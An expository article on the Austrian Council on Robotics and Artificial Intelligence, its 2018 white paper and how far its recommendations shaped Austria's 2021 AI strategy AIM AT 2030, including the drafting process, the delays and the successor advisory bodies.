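# The Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence and Austria's 2021 AI strategy, AIM AT 2030

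## What was the council, and what did its white paper recommend?

The Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence (ACRAI; in German, Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz) was a group of nine experts who advised Austria's technology ministry from 2017. In November 2018 it published a white paper, *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten* ("Shaping Austria's future positively with robotics and AI"). In a cabinet paper later that year, BMVIT and BMDW's *Bundesstrategie für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), two ministers named the white paper as one basis for the national AI strategy. The federal government adopted that strategy, Artificial Intelligence Mission Austria 2030 (AIM AT 2030), in 2021. The technology ministry, by then called BMK, published it as *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021).

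It is usually hard to tell whether an expert council's advice changed anything. Here, the advice and the policy are both published, and ministers declared the link between them in advance, so readers can compare the two idea by idea. Similarities alone would not prove that the council influenced the policy, because the European Commission was working on the same questions in the same years and the council drew on its work.

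### The council and its mandate

The Ministry for Transport, Innovation and Technology (BMVIT) presented the council in August 2017 at the European Forum Alpbach, a yearly conference in the Tyrol. On 24 August the minister, the Social Democrat Jörg Leichtfried, discussed robots and jobs there with two of the new members in the session *The robots are coming. Be (not) afraid!* The ministry's fact sheet from that month, *Akzeptanz von Robotern*, gives the results of a survey of 1,000 residents by the polling institute SORA. Before the council had met, 67% of those surveyed already agreed strongly or fairly that Austria needed a comprehensive strategy for dealing with robots, and the same share wanted the law to specify the workplaces in which robots may replace people.

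The council first met on 24 October 2017. Sabine Köszegi, professor of labour science and organisation at TU Wien, chaired it, with Matthias Scheutz as her deputy. Scheutz is a cognitive and computer scientist who runs a human-robot interaction laboratory at Tufts University in Massachusetts. Andreas Kugi specialises in automation and control, and Corinna Engelhardt-Nowitzki in industrial engineering. Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher of technology, Martina Mara a psychologist who studies how people react to robots, and Erich Schweighofer a lawyer who specialises in legal informatics. Sylvia Kuba came from the Vienna Chamber of Labour, the statutory body that represents employees. The ministry had also promised a seat to the Federation of Austrian Industries but had not named anyone for it by August. Franz Höller, chief technology officer of the Linz company KEBA, presumably filled it, since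 he is the only one of the nine members missing from the ministry's August list. Köszegi and Coeckelbergh also sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI.

The ministry gave the council three tasks: to identify the opportunities and risks of robots, autonomous systems and AI; to draw up guiding principles as a strategic framework for the ministry's own work in the field; and to regularly turn those principles into recommendations and practical proposals for the minister. The principles were to cover economic conditions that favour innovation, a legal framework for safe use, early detection of possible harms, and information for the public.

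The council called itself an advisory organ of the BMVIT, and the OECD's page *AI in Austria* likewise credits the minister of that ministry with founding it. Die Presse (2018) therefore overstated its standing by describing it as an advisory body to the federal government. Its means were modest. According to *Die Roboter kommen!*, in the business magazine Die Macher, the ministry set aside one million euros, and Mara accepted an unpaid four-year seat. Leichtfried's successor, Norbert Hofer (2018), told the upper house of parliament that his ministry spent 1.8 million euros a year on a separate, more general research council. Judging by that council's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2017*, the AI council used the same Vienna address and may have shared its offices.

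A body of this kind can publish and give advice when a minister asks for it, but it cannot spend public money on a programme, change a law or instruct an official. The council's mandate was narrower still, because it tied the council's principles to the activities of one ministry, the BMVIT, which dealt with transport, research and technology. Its members nevertheless addressed their recommendations to every ministry concerned, "necessarily", as they put it, because schools, retraining and criminal law belonged to other ministers. Those ministers had not appointed the council and did not have to respond to it, so its advice on these matters depended on how far the BMVIT's minister was willing to promote it. Even in the cabinet paper, BMVIT and BMDW placed each drafting group under a ministry and promised the council only close coordination.

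On 22 November 2018, the day the council presented the white paper, Hofer (2018) told the lower house that the council mattered because ethical and social questions needed answers: what would happen to driving schools once cars drive themselves, how far robots should go in nursing care, and who listens in through a voice assistant at home.

### Cornerstones, fields and principles

The council wrote about "autonomous cognitive systems", its term for robots and AI systems that perceive, decide and act with some independence. It organized its advice in three overlapping ways, which makes the white paper harder to read than necessary.

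Three cornerstones describe how the state should act. "Smart governance" means a strategy process in which citizens and interested groups take part. "Smart innovation" means research and investment policy aimed at areas where Austria can succeed, with attention to its many small and medium-sized firms. "Smart regulation" means rules that protect people and fundamental rights without needlessly holding back innovation.

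The white paper sets out four fields in which the state should act: technology, research and the economy; work and qualification; society and law; and public awareness. All but work and qualification closely follow the council's mandate, which does not list that field as a separate subject. The council, which was chaired by a labour scientist and included a member from the Chamber of Labour, gave it as many pages as society and law.

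Finally there are five principles that policymakers should observe throughout:

- respect for the ethical principles and values of the European Union
- safety of the technology
- responsibility that stays with humans
- regard for social and ecological consequences
- broad involvement of citizens in debate on fundamental questions

Under the heading of European values, the council asked for "explainable AI", meaning systems whose decisions the people affected can follow. It mentioned two techniques being discussed at the time. An "ethical black box" would store information about a system's algorithms and decision rules so that someone could reconstruct a decision later. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change would have led to a different result, such as how much more income would have secured a loan. The council called for transparency only as far as it is technically possible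 and helps to protect people. It used "safety" to mean protection from accidents and attackers, and also whether people feel safe around a machine. Die Macher had reported in 2017 that this last point was a particular concern of Mara's.

The council argued its principle on responsibility most carefully. It granted that a self-driving car may face ethical choices, such as whether to run a stop sign to avoid a rear-end collision or, in the extreme case, whose life to protect when a crash is unavoidable. Such a car could be considered a moral agent in some practical sense. The council left the moral status of machines open but held that they neither can nor should bear moral responsibility, so humans must keep it. It also recommended building computational checks on behaviour directly into the machine's design, because manufacturers might otherwise think that human responsibility makes ethical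 safeguards in the machine unnecessary.

### A strategy in steps

The white paper's most distinctive advice was that the government should adopt an incremental strategy, revising it in steps through monitoring and feedback instead of fixing it once in a complete plan. The council argued that the problems are complex, the technology moves fast, and nobody has the full information that a long-term plan would need. An earlier chapter gives some support for this by summarising research on AI forecasts from 1950 to 2012. The research found little agreement among experts, no sign that they predicted better than laypeople, and a tendency to place the breakthrough 15 to 25 years ahead.

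The council wanted the government to monitor research and technology continuously, build regular reviews into the process, and start immediately on urgent protections and measures with quick returns. It called this "strategizing", which its glossary defines so broadly (all practical measures by which people develop long-term aims and plans) that the term adds little. The council did not propose who should do the monitoring, how often reviews should take place, or what findings should lead to a change of course. It applied the same idea to its own white paper, which it called provisional.

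The council recommended that citizens take part while the government drafted the strategy. As a model it pointed to the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI, a set of ethical principles that the Université de Montréal developed with public consultation. The council's reasons for participation were somewhat at odds. It wanted to take people's needs and fears seriously and to debate how society should divide paid and unpaid work between humans and machines. But it also described the purpose as informing people and raising their acceptance of the technology, which is closer to public relations. The only concrete measures it proposed, kindergarten and school visits to research laboratories and an interactive website at the council, serve this second purpose. The council did not explain how a citizen's objection would reach the text of the strategy.

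### Money, trials and retraining

The council recommended "targeted and significant" public investment in robotics and AI, along with the infrastructure to use them, but named no sum. Martin Kugler, who reported on the white paper in Die Presse, found its statements general but important and added figures of his own. Germany had just promised about three billion euros in additional money by 2025 and 100 new professorships, while Austria's research promotion agency was already putting some 100 million euros a year into the area. The council did not want Austria to measure itself against Germany, let alone China or the United States. It said a small research community should occupy niches and set clear priorities, but did not specify which niches.

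The advice on use cases, the particular industries and applications in which the state should support early adoption, has the same gap, because the council explained how to choose them but left the choice to the government. It recommended that the government choose them as soon as possible, consider how well it could control the conditions, and separate unproblematic uses from sensitive ones. The government would then use what it learned to inform funding rules and innovation policy.

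The council recommended sandboxes and testbeds for sensitive uses, where the risk is high or the consequences are unclear. The white paper's glossary defines a testbed as a scientific platform for experiments or research, and a sandbox, in the programmer's sense, as an isolated area where nothing one does affects the outside world. In AI policy, "sandbox" more often means a regulatory sandbox (Reallabor in German), a legally bounded trial in which a new technology is tested under supervision before general rules allow it. The council came close to this meaning, since it wanted researchers, companies and politicians to learn from the trials together. But it did not propose suspending any rules during a trial or name an authority to supervise one, and a regulatory sandbox requires both.

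The chapter on technology briefly discusses data that public bodies collect. The council called for a strategy for this data that would also protect citizens' legitimate interests, and gave health data for research as its example. It did not discuss consent, anonymisation or access for companies, although the success of such a strategy would depend on them.

The council distrusted the well-known forecast that automation threatens almost every second job, because the models behind it do not distinguish between single tasks and whole occupations. It preferred the OECD's estimate of 14% of jobs and the 9% estimate for Austria from the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna. It also cited the OECD's finding that about 32% of jobs would probably change considerably. Companies in a World Economic Forum survey expected 54% of their staff to need some retraining between 2018 and 2022, and 10% to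 need more than a year of it. The council concluded from this evidence that training and retraining were urgently needed, from basic digital skills for everyone to data science and robotics for specialists, with particular effort to bring girls and women into technical subjects.

The council was also concerned about insecure work. Assistance systems let people with few qualifications do more complex tasks. For example, satellite navigation lets taxi drivers work without learning the streets. This may preserve jobs that would otherwise disappear, or create more badly paid and precarious ones. The council insisted that the state must counter the second outcome "through suitable measures" but did not name any. It likewise left social protection for people outside paid work as a hard question for Austrians to discuss.

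### Social robots and the law

Social robots are machines that converse with people, imitate emotion, or have faces and eyes that encourage attachment. The council devoted several pages to them, and its endnotes cite work by two of its own members, Scheutz on one-sided emotional bonds and Mara on why very humanlike machines seem eerie. People attribute intentions to robots, feel sympathy for them and, in some experiments, even lie for them. Some of these reactions occur even with robot vacuum cleaners. The council feared that a machine could exploit such attachment to manipulate its user, or that the user might become less willing to put effort into human relationships. It recommended further research.

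The council also examined in detail software that predicts how individuals will behave. American courts were using such programs to estimate whether offenders would reoffend, and employers were using them to judge applicants from recorded interviews. If the training data contain old prejudices, the predictions will repeat them, often in a way nobody can trace. The council noted that EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions but did not then require anyone to disclose the algorithm. The council wanted remedies at European level.

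As a general legal measure, the council recommended reviewing existing law and ethical standards and filling the gaps in step with the European Commission. It also recommended tools for certification and auditing. In certification, a body checks a product against a standard and attests that it complies. An audit examines how a system actually works or how its operator runs it. The council saw a need to check automated decisions against legal and ethical standards, but it did not specify which standards to use, who would do the checking, or whether the checks should be compulsory.

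The white paper's recommendations on liability come closest to a legislative proposal. Under Austrian law, a fault in a machine is not itself unlawful conduct, so when a robot causes damage, unlawful conduct has to be attributed to its keeper, owner, user or manufacturer. The council wanted to keep the principles of the law of damages and define the duties under them more precisely. It suggested stricter maintenance duties and wider use of the existing rules on strict liability (the keeper of a dangerous thing pays even when not at fault) and product liability.

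The council expected the duty of care in criminal law to shift from users towards manufacturers and keepers. Because that could leave cases in which no individual is guilty, it proposed holding companies and other associations criminally responsible, a concept already present in Austrian law. It left the question of whether robots should one day have legal personality for later, as less pressing than rules for their use.

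## How did the government turn the white paper into a strategy between 2018 and 2021?

On 23 November 2018, one day after the council presented the white paper, technology minister Norbert Hofer of the Freedom Party and digital minister Margarete Schramböck of the People's Party signed the cabinet paper that started work on the AI strategy. One day is hardly enough to plan a national strategy around a new report, so their officials had presumably either read a draft or begun planning without it. They knew the white paper was coming, since Schramböck had announced it for that autumn in *Realizing the potential of artificial intelligence via an EU-wide AI plan*, an article from Austria's EU presidency in the second half of 2018.

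### The cabinet paper

The ministers named three bases for the strategy: the white paper, the European Commission's 2018 communication on AI, and international studies by the consultancy McKinsey, the OECD and a United States government committee. They listed the white paper first but did not say which parts of the strategy should rest on it. BMVIT and BMDW required the drafters to coordinate closely with the council, involve as many interest groups as possible, separate what Austria could do alone from what needed European action, and concentrate on measures that the government could put into practice and pay for.

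The cabinet paper lists eleven goals:

- responsible use of AI for the common good, with less dependence on global monopolies
- early detection of dangers, and AI applications that someone can check
- world-class research in key areas or niches
- an international reputation as a place for AI research and innovation
- transfer of AI to small and medium-sized firms, and better conditions for start-ups
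- a legal framework that makes AI safe to use and meets EU requirements
- public awareness and dialogue, with civil society taking part
- AI-supported public services and a more modern administration
- education and training
- uses of AI in health care, and markets for Austrian health companies
- the introduction of AI in policing and criminal investigation

Most of these goals have some counterpart among the council's recommendations, but those for public administration and policing have none. The health goal is a borderline case, since the council had mentioned health data for research but not the export prospects of Austrian companies. The council had discussed software that predicts reoffending mainly as a source of hidden discrimination, whereas the ministers wanted the police to adopt AI and attached no condition to that goal.

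The goal for public administration probably came from the digital ministry. In the same article, Schramböck described a three-stage plan unlike anything in the council's advice. Officials would first learn about AI and try it out within government, then translate laws into a form that machines can process. Finally, software would find redundant regulations, simplify them and even draft new laws.

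The ministers wanted the working groups to be in place in December 2018 and start work in January 2019, with an interim report in May and a finished strategy in the third quarter.

### Seven groups under four ministries

The ministers planned seven working groups and put a ministry in charge of each. The last column of the table shows which of the white paper's four fields is closest to each group.

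| Working group | Lead ministry | Nearest field in the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Research and innovation | Technology (BMVIT) | Technology, research and the economy |
| AI in industry and the economy | Digital (BMDW) | Technology, research and the economy |
| Infrastructure for industrial leadership | Technology (BMVIT) | Technology, research and the economy |
| Qualification, education and training | Education (BMBWF) | Work and qualification |
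| Society, ethics and the labour market | Social affairs (BMASGK) | Society and law; work and qualification |
| AI governance, security and law | Digital (BMDW) | Society and law |
| AI in the public sector | Digital (BMDW) | None |

The groups matched the council's fields only loosely. Three groups shared the council's first field, while a single group had to cover society, ethics and the labour market, on which the council had written at length. Public awareness, the council's fourth field, had no group of its own, even though the ministers had made it one of their goals. The group on society, ethics and the labour market seems to have handled it, since the government's booklet on the strategy covers public dialogue under that heading.

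The council led none of the groups. Each was to have a chair, a deputy, a secretary and members from the relevant interest groups, and was to work through a list of questions to set goals and plan how to achieve them. The technology ministry, the council's patron, coordinated the whole process, which gave it a strong position. But the digital ministry led three groups and the technology ministry led two. One of the digital ministry's groups dealt with law, the subject of the council's most detailed proposals.

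*AIM AT 2030* (Wiesmüller, 2019), a foreword to an issue of an engineering journal, gives the fullest account of what followed. Michael Wiesmüller was a technology ministry official who had worked on the strategy. He counted 150 experts from research, business and administration in seven parallel groups, which discussed fields of action and proposed concrete options. Several international conferences, a summit for interest groups and online consultations supplemented their work. Two of the groups had new titles by then. The infrastructure group now covered AI for infrastructure as well as infrastructure for AI. The governance group had added *Gefahrenabwehr*, a police-law term for averting dangers, to its title, and may have taken on the policing goal.

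Later official figures are slightly higher. In the cabinet paper that accompanied the finished strategy in 2021, BMK counted 160 experts in 14 thematic workshops. In her foreword to the strategy, Digital Austria's *AIM AT 2030*, the minister Leonore Gewessler gave the number as more than 160. These figures almost certainly describe the same exercise, perhaps with a few late additions.

It is unclear whether any council members sat in the groups, though it would be odd if none did, given how small the Austrian research community is. Neither Wiesmüller nor BMK named the participants or mentioned any role for the council in the groups' work. Their accounts therefore give no evidence of the close coordination that the 2018 cabinet paper promised.

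### The booklet and the study of Austria's potential

As a first step, the ministers had promised a "Mission Statement-Folder" showing what Austria could do in AI and within what framework. Their two ministries were to write it with the help of the council's expertise. The ministries did publish a booklet in German and English, BMIMI's *AIM AT 2030*, with the imprint "Wien 2018". (BMIMI is the technology ministry's present abbreviation.) BMK's later history of the process also dates the booklet to 2018 and calls it a vision paper. It is very probably the promised folder, since the publishers, purpose and year match, although BMK did not say so outright.

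According to the imprint, four officials from the two ministries wrote the booklet with Erich Prem of the consultancy eutema and Bernhard Dachs of the Austrian Institute of Technology. None of them belonged to the council. They explained to a general audience what AI is and where Austrian firms already used it, from passport control to detecting skin disease. They also reported that the federal government had spent 349.9 million euros on AI research between 2012 and 2017, roughly 58 million a year.

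The booklet closes with seven "future fields" for policy, whose names match those of the seven working groups almost word for word. The government had therefore fixed the structure of the debate before the experts met. The booklet gives each field only a paragraph or two, with aims but no measures.

Little of the council's reasoning had reached the ministries' booklet, as its short passage on ethics shows. The ministries asked how far anyone may treat people unequally on the basis of what AI reveals about them, and who is responsible for what an autonomous system does. They wrote that only a broad public dialogue could answer such questions, although the council had just answered the second at some length, saying that humans are responsible. On law, the ministries worried mainly that legal uncertainty would slow the spread of AI, and they saw little point in special national rules for a global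 technology.

The technology ministry also commissioned a study of the Austrian AI sector, *AI in Österreich* (BMIMI, 2019). Prem wrote it with Sascha Ruhland of the research institute KMU Forschung Austria between October 2018 and May 2019, starting before the white paper came out. The ministry wanted figures because nobody had surveyed the field in Austria. Prem and Ruhland combined existing statistics on companies, research grants and employment with expert interviews, and compared the AI strategies of other countries.

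Prem and Ruhland identified about 600 companies active in AI, a very small share of all Austrian firms. Roughly a third of them developed software or processed data, a quarter were business and market consultants, and 28% were manufacturers. The share of companies active in AI was highest in pharmaceutical manufacturing and oil refining, at 20% each, followed by insurance at 8%. These percentages depend on how an AI company is defined, and Prem and Ruhland conceded that the boundary between AI developers and consultants was blurred.

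The biggest obstacle was a shortage of staff at every level of training. Even computer science graduates did not necessarily know enough about AI. Small and medium-sized firms often lacked experience and sufficient data of good quality, and hesitated to trust systems whose results they could not explain. Austrian researchers covered the main branches of AI well, but they worked in many small groups, few of which had reached critical mass in any one subject.

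The council's advice had lacked this kind of evidence. The council had told the government to pick niches and use cases without saying which. Prem and Ruhland at least identified vehicle and mechanical engineering as existing strengths, and trade and construction as large industries where they found little AI. Their finding on skills also supported the council's call for training, though for a different reason. The council had been thinking mostly of workers whose jobs would change, while Prem and Ruhland were thinking of companies that could not recruit.

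### Two years late

The study is dated May 2019, the month the interim report was due. The governing coalition of the People's Party and the Freedom Party broke up that month, Hofer left office, and a caretaker government took over in June. BMK later wrote that because of this change the ministries could not complete the strategy in the form and scope they had wanted.

Some work continued. Officials gathered the groups' interim findings into a report, *Zusammenfassung der Ergebnisse der Experten zur Erarbeitung eines Strategieplans für Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Summary of the experts' results for drawing up a strategic plan for AI"), which went to the caretaker cabinet in October 2019. A month later Wiesmüller called the completion of the strategy imminent, but it took almost two more years.

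In January 2020 the People's Party formed a new coalition with the Greens. Its programme again called for an AI strategy, and in the spring the two ministries resumed work from the 2019 report. Schramböck returned to the digital ministry. Gewessler, a Green, took over the technology ministry, which became the BMK and made climate policy its top priority. The change of government affected the strategy's content as well as its schedule. The 2018 cabinet paper had listed climate protection only as one of many areas where AI might be useful, but the 2021 cabinet paper made it one of six strategic goals. Gewessler announced in her foreword that "AI for Green" would be her ministry's focus in the coming years.

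In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), the federal court of audit (Rechnungshof) likewise attributed the delay partly to the two changes of government, without listing the other causes. The changes of government explain roughly the first year of the delay, from May 2019 to the spring of 2020, but not why the ministries then needed well over a year to finish the text. The experts had already done their part, and the original plan had allowed nine months for the whole process.

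The pandemic reached Austria just as work resumed and probably slowed the two ministries down, but BMK mentioned it only as a reason to want an economic recovery. The EU's plans for regulation may also have delayed the strategy. BMK wrote that the strategy took account of the Commission's white paper on AI and of its draft AI regulation, which appeared in April 2021. Ministers adopted the strategy five months later, so they may have waited for the draft, but the timing does not prove that they did.

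In 2018 the Commission asked all EU member states to produce a national AI strategy by mid-2019. By May 2021, according to the Rechnungshof, 20 had produced one and Austria was among the seven that had not. Germany, France and Sweden had published theirs in 2018.

Gewessler and Schramböck presented the strategy to the press shortly before the Alpbach technology talks in August 2021. As APA-Science's *"Menschzentrierte" KI-Strategie ohne Finanzierungspfad* reported at the time, it contained no comprehensive funding plan, although the 2018 cabinet paper had called for measures that the government could finance. The two ministers signed the accompanying cabinet paper on 14 September 2021, and the cabinet adopted the strategy that month. This was a modest step legally, since the ministers asked their colleagues to take note of the strategy and to instruct each responsible minister to carry out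 the measures in their own area.

In that paper, BMK began the history of the strategy with the founding of the council in 2017, followed by the booklet and the cabinet decision of 2018. It left out the white paper, which the ministers had named first among their sources three years earlier.

### The end of the council and its successors

The council still existed, at least in name, when the cabinet adopted the strategy. On 18 October 2021, guests on *Politik am Ring*, the Austrian parliament's discussion programme, discussed whether the strategy was ambitious enough. The transcript, *Zurück aus der Zukunft* (2021), lists one of them, Sabine Köszegi, as a representative of the council. The council probably ended soon afterwards, since Coeckelbergh's list of his advisory posts, *policy advising*, gives his membership as 2017 to 2021.

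It is less clear why the council ended. The simplest explanation is that the members' terms ran out, since Martina Mara accepted a four-year seat in 2017 and the council first met that October. The ministry may also have thought that the council had served its purpose once the strategy was complete. The council ended just as the government began to carry out the strategy, when the monitoring and revision its members had recommended would have had to start.

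At the end of 2021 the government set up the AI Policy Forum, a working group of officials from all the ministries, to monitor the strategy's measures and coordinate the ministries' work. Outside experts had no permanent equivalent of the council until 2024, when parliament passed a law creating an AI advisory board (Beirat für Künstliche Intelligenz). The chancellor nominates three of its eleven members and the finance minister nominates eight, all with expertise in ethics, research, economics, law or technology. The board first met in February 2024. Its tasks are to advise the federal government and the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator RTR, to follow developments in the technology, and to contribute to the national AI strategy. On paper it is considerably stronger than the council, which one minister had founded to advise a single ministry.

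On 7 October 2024 the board's chair, Horst Bischof, signed *Empfehlung für die Schaffung von Rahmenbedingungen zur optimalen Entwicklung und Nutzung* (2024), a joint recommendation with FORWIT, the government's research council. The two bodies wanted the next government to revise AIM AT 2030 completely, so that it would cover large language models, and only then to draw up a plan with all the ministries for carrying it out. The ministries had already been working on such a plan for a year, and they published it that November as an update to the existing strategy, with 47 measures. The Rechnungshof agreed with the board that the 2021 text was out of date.

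It is unclear how much influence the board has had since then. Responsibility within the government has moved to the Chancellery. The digital ministry's section for digitalisation, which looks after the AI strategy, moved to the finance ministry in 2022 and to the Chancellery in May 2024. Since April 2025 the Chancellery has also been legally responsible for coordinating AI policy. In 2026 the Chancellery, the foreign ministry and the ministry for housing, culture, media and sport took a plan for AI in public administration to the cabinet, BKA, BMWKMS and BMEIA's *Public AI Initiative zur Modernisierung der Verwaltung* (2026). The technology ministry was not a sponsor.

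## Which of the council's ideas are in the 2021 strategy, and which are missing?

The government set three goals in the 2021 strategy: to use AI for the common good, to make Austria an internationally recognised place for AI research and innovation, and to keep its economy competitive. BMK grouped the measures under two headings. "Trustworthy AI" covers ethics, law, work, technical standards, safety and public dialogue. "AI ecosystem" covers data, research, infrastructure, education, business, finance and public administration. A separate volume, BMK's *Strategie der Bundesregierung für Künstliche Intelligenz Annex* (2021), discusses eleven fields in which Austria could use AI, including energy, farming, health and schools.

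In the epilogue, BMK listed 64 measures and marked which of the three goals each one serves, but gave no deadline, budget or lead ministry for any of them. The verb is therefore the best clue to how firmly the government committed itself. "Wird" means that it will do something, while "wird prüfen" means only that it will examine whether to do it, which a ministry can do without taking any further action. About a quarter of the measures are wholly or partly promises to examine or evaluate something.

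| The council's idea | The government's wording in 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the strategy in steps | "wird … erneuert werden" (will be renewed) | Promised |
| Review the law and fill gaps | "wird … überprüfen und gegebenenfalls anpassen" (will review and, if necessary, adapt) | Promised |
| Treat safety and security together | "unterstützt" (supports) work on methods for safe systems | Promised |
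| Bring women and girls into technical fields | "wird Gleichstellungspolitik … verfolgen" (will pursue equality policy) | Promised |
| Give the public factual information | "wird umfassend informieren" (will inform comprehensively) | Promised |
| Train and retrain workers | "wird … vorantreiben" (will press ahead with) AI training for occupations | Promised |
| Invest significantly | "sollen … fortgesetzt und weiter ausgebaut werden" (are to continue and expand) | Promised, without a sum |
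| Involve citizens in the drafting | "wird … anregen und vorantreiben" (will encourage and advance) a public dialogue | Promised for a later stage |
| Set up sandboxes for sensitive uses | "wird … prüfen" (will examine) | Only to be examined |
| Develop auditing tools | "wird … Konzepte … prüfen" (will examine concepts) | Only to be examined |
| Observe how work changes | "wird die Gründung … prüfen" (will examine the founding) of an observatory | Only to be examined |
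| Define duties and liability for damage | "muss … geklärt werden" (must be clarified) | Only to be examined |
| Study social robots and emotional attachment | None | Absent |
| Hold companies criminally responsible | None | Absent |
| Return later to legal personality for robots | None | Absent |
| Protect people shut out of paid work | None | Absent |

### Promises close to the council's advice

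The government adopted the idea of an incremental strategy almost entirely. It called its strategy "agile", meaning open to changes and additions, and promised to evaluate it regularly while carrying it out. A working group of officials from several ministries would press for updates. But the council had wanted the state to monitor research and technology continuously, and BMK promised only to track the strategy's implementation. Neither the council nor BMK said how often the government should revise the strategy. BMK set an interval only for manufacturing, promising a roadmap with yearly adjustments in the annex.

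The first revision took three years. Digital Austria, the government's digitalisation portal, announced that the ministries were revising the strategy and would present the result in 2024. BMK's *Umsetzungsplan 2024* (2024) appeared that November and listed measures from all twelve ministries that were already under way or being planned. BMK described it as a first interim report and a supplement to the strategy. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* treats the plan as a review that updated the original measures and made them more concrete. That is fair, but the government had promised updated versions of the strategy itself, and the plan did not change the 2021 text. By 2026 the government was also publishing separate plans for single subjects, such as AI skills and public administration.

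The council wanted a legal review to find gaps that leave people unprotected. The government promised to look for gaps and also for obstacles to developing and using trustworthy AI. One review can do both, although a company and a consumer may disagree about whether a rule is an obstacle or a protection.

BMK distinguished between safety (protection from dangers that the AI application itself creates) and security (protection from attack). Like the council, it wanted developers to combine the two. It left out the council's point that people should also feel safe around a machine, and relied on strong technical standards to create trust.

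The strategy's promises on women are among its more specific ones. The government would use funding programmes to raise the share of women among AI developers, and support mentoring and networks. BMK also warned of gender bias in automated hiring and in software that rates employees' performance. Progress since then looks poor. Digital Austria's *Aktionsplan KI-Kompetenzen* (2026) puts women's share of jobs in information and communications technology at 19.5% and describes their share of AI talent as still very low. The 2021 strategy set no target for measuring progress.

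The government went into more detail on education than the council had. It aimed to turn basic digital education in lower secondary schools from a compulsory exercise into a full subject, with at least four hours in the timetable. It also promised more places for AI and technical subjects at vocational colleges, AI content in teacher training, and measures to reduce drop-out from technical degrees. The council had been mainly concerned with employees whose jobs would change. BMK agreed that retraining was central, but most measures in its education chapter are for schools and universities.

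The government also promised to "demystify" AI by giving the public scientifically sound information through every available channel, including social media and video platforms. The council had also wanted to separate AI from science fiction. But BMK itself described AI rather optimistically. It wrote that most existing systems work in narrow niches and bring clear benefits without recognisable side effects, although its introduction had warned of biased algorithms, deepfakes and automated disinformation.

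The strategy contains a narrower version of the council's principle that responsibility stays with humans. It states that humans should continue to make important decisions and supervise AI systems. Schramböck took a firmer position on public administration in her foreword, writing that machines may support decisions that directly affect people but humans must always make them. The council's principle also covered who bears moral responsibility when a machine has already acted on its own.

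The meaning of "ethics by design" changed similarly. The council had recommended building computational checks into machines to restrain their behaviour. The government used the phrase for technical standards that require unbiased design, equal treatment and care with sensitive data. A developer could meet such standards without building in any of the council's checks.

### Promises to examine

The government explained regulatory sandboxes better than the council had. BMK described them as trials confined to a limited area, period or group of users, whose results could help lawmakers write better rules. It also recognised that sandboxes would need their own legal basis, which the council had not discussed. But the government promised only to examine whether to make them possible in "strategic areas" such as health. The council had wanted sandboxes where the risk was high or the consequences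 unclear, while BMK wanted them to reflect the needs of companies, public administration and applied research. BMK did ask for technology assessment and ethical consideration alongside the trials.

The wording is firmer in the annex, where the government "will establish" a research funding line for manufacturing, using sandboxes, test fields and pilot trials. This line was to be part of an AI funding programme, but in the main volume the government had promised only to examine whether to create such a programme. The promise therefore depended on two decisions the government had not yet made.

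The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires Austria, like every member state, to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. The original deadline was August 2026. It is unclear whether Austria had one in operation by late 2026.

The council had asked the government to develop auditing tools. The government promised to examine "concepts" for auditing with national and European experts. BMK did say that audits of machine learning systems that run critical infrastructure should show how the system was built and why it made its decisions. On certification, the government promised to help shape the uniform procedure in the Commission's draft. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show that the systems meet its requirements before putting them on the market. In many cases providers may carry out this assessment themselves, so the Act does not create a general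 system of independent audits. Its rules for high-risk systems take effect in stages.

The council had called close observation of the labour market a central task without suggesting who should do it. In the strategy, the government promised only to examine whether to found a "socio-economic observatory" that would regularly describe how AI changes work, develop positive scenarios for the future and make proposals to politicians. It did commit itself to supporting European and international observatories, which could exchange information with national bodies. The AI Act does not require a national observatory for work, and it is unclear whether Austria ever founded one.

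Among the subjects the government took up, it did the least with the council's ideas on liability. The council had suggested stricter maintenance duties and wider use of strict and product liability. Three years later, BMK again asked whether the existing rules on product liability and product safety were enough, especially for systems that continue to learn. In the annex, it listed liability in health care among the matters still to clarify. It neither adopted the council's suggestions nor explained why not. The government may have preferred to wait for European rules, since it wanted to avoid separate national solutions for AI.

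### Money

The council had asked for "targeted and significant" public investment. BMK named two sums for AI projects. One was 7 million euros for "AI for Green", a call for research proposals that opened in 2021. The other was 4 million euros that the state development bank, Austria Wirtschaftsservice, awarded to company projects in 2020 and 2021, with up to 200,000 euros for each. Both programmes began before the cabinet adopted the strategy, so neither sum was new money resulting from it.

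These sums are small compared with what Austria was already spending. Between 2012 and 2020 the federal government gave about 910 million euros to AI through the research promotion agency FFG, or roughly 101 million a year. The two programmes' 11 million euros are about a ninth of that yearly average. If the 910 million covers the same kinds of grant as the 349.9 million reported in the ministries' booklet for 2012 to 2017, average annual spending more than tripled, from about 58 million in those years to about 187 million in 2018 to 2020. Part of that rise may be only because more applicants, or the agency, had begun to describe projects as AI.

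Austria was therefore investing significant amounts by its own standards, but the strategy did not commit it to any future level. The government said targeted public funding "is to" continue and expand, and it would strengthen AI within existing programmes. It promised only to examine endowed professorships and consider a computing cluster near the universities. Germany, by comparison, had announced 100 new chairs in 2018. In the annex, BMK mentioned a planned fund of 20 million euros a year for the digital transformation of traditional media. AI applications were only one possible use of that money, and parliament and the European Commission still had to approve the fund.

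The council had also told the government to concentrate on niches. The strategy names some strengths, above all embedded systems (computers built into other products, such as cars), along with vehicle and mechanical engineering. But it covers eleven fields of application, so the government hardly narrowed its focus. The government also promised a database of successful AI projects, mainly for small and medium-sized firms. Companies could learn from these projects, as the council had wanted, but the database would not show the government which cases to support first.

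### Citizens and robots

The council had recommended involving citizens in drafting the strategy. BMK called the strategy participatory because experts had helped to draft it, and promised to involve citizens broadly in carrying out the measures. It also admitted that some groups had not been able to take part in the drafting, and said the strategy would be open to them as it developed.

This change matters because people who join during the drafting can object to a goal, whereas those who join later can usually influence only how officials pursue it. The strategy was supposed to be revised regularly, so later participation could still have affected the goals in the next version. BMK listed suitable formats, including citizens' forums, open discussion events and exhibitions. But like the council, it did not explain how the results would reach the officials revising the text.

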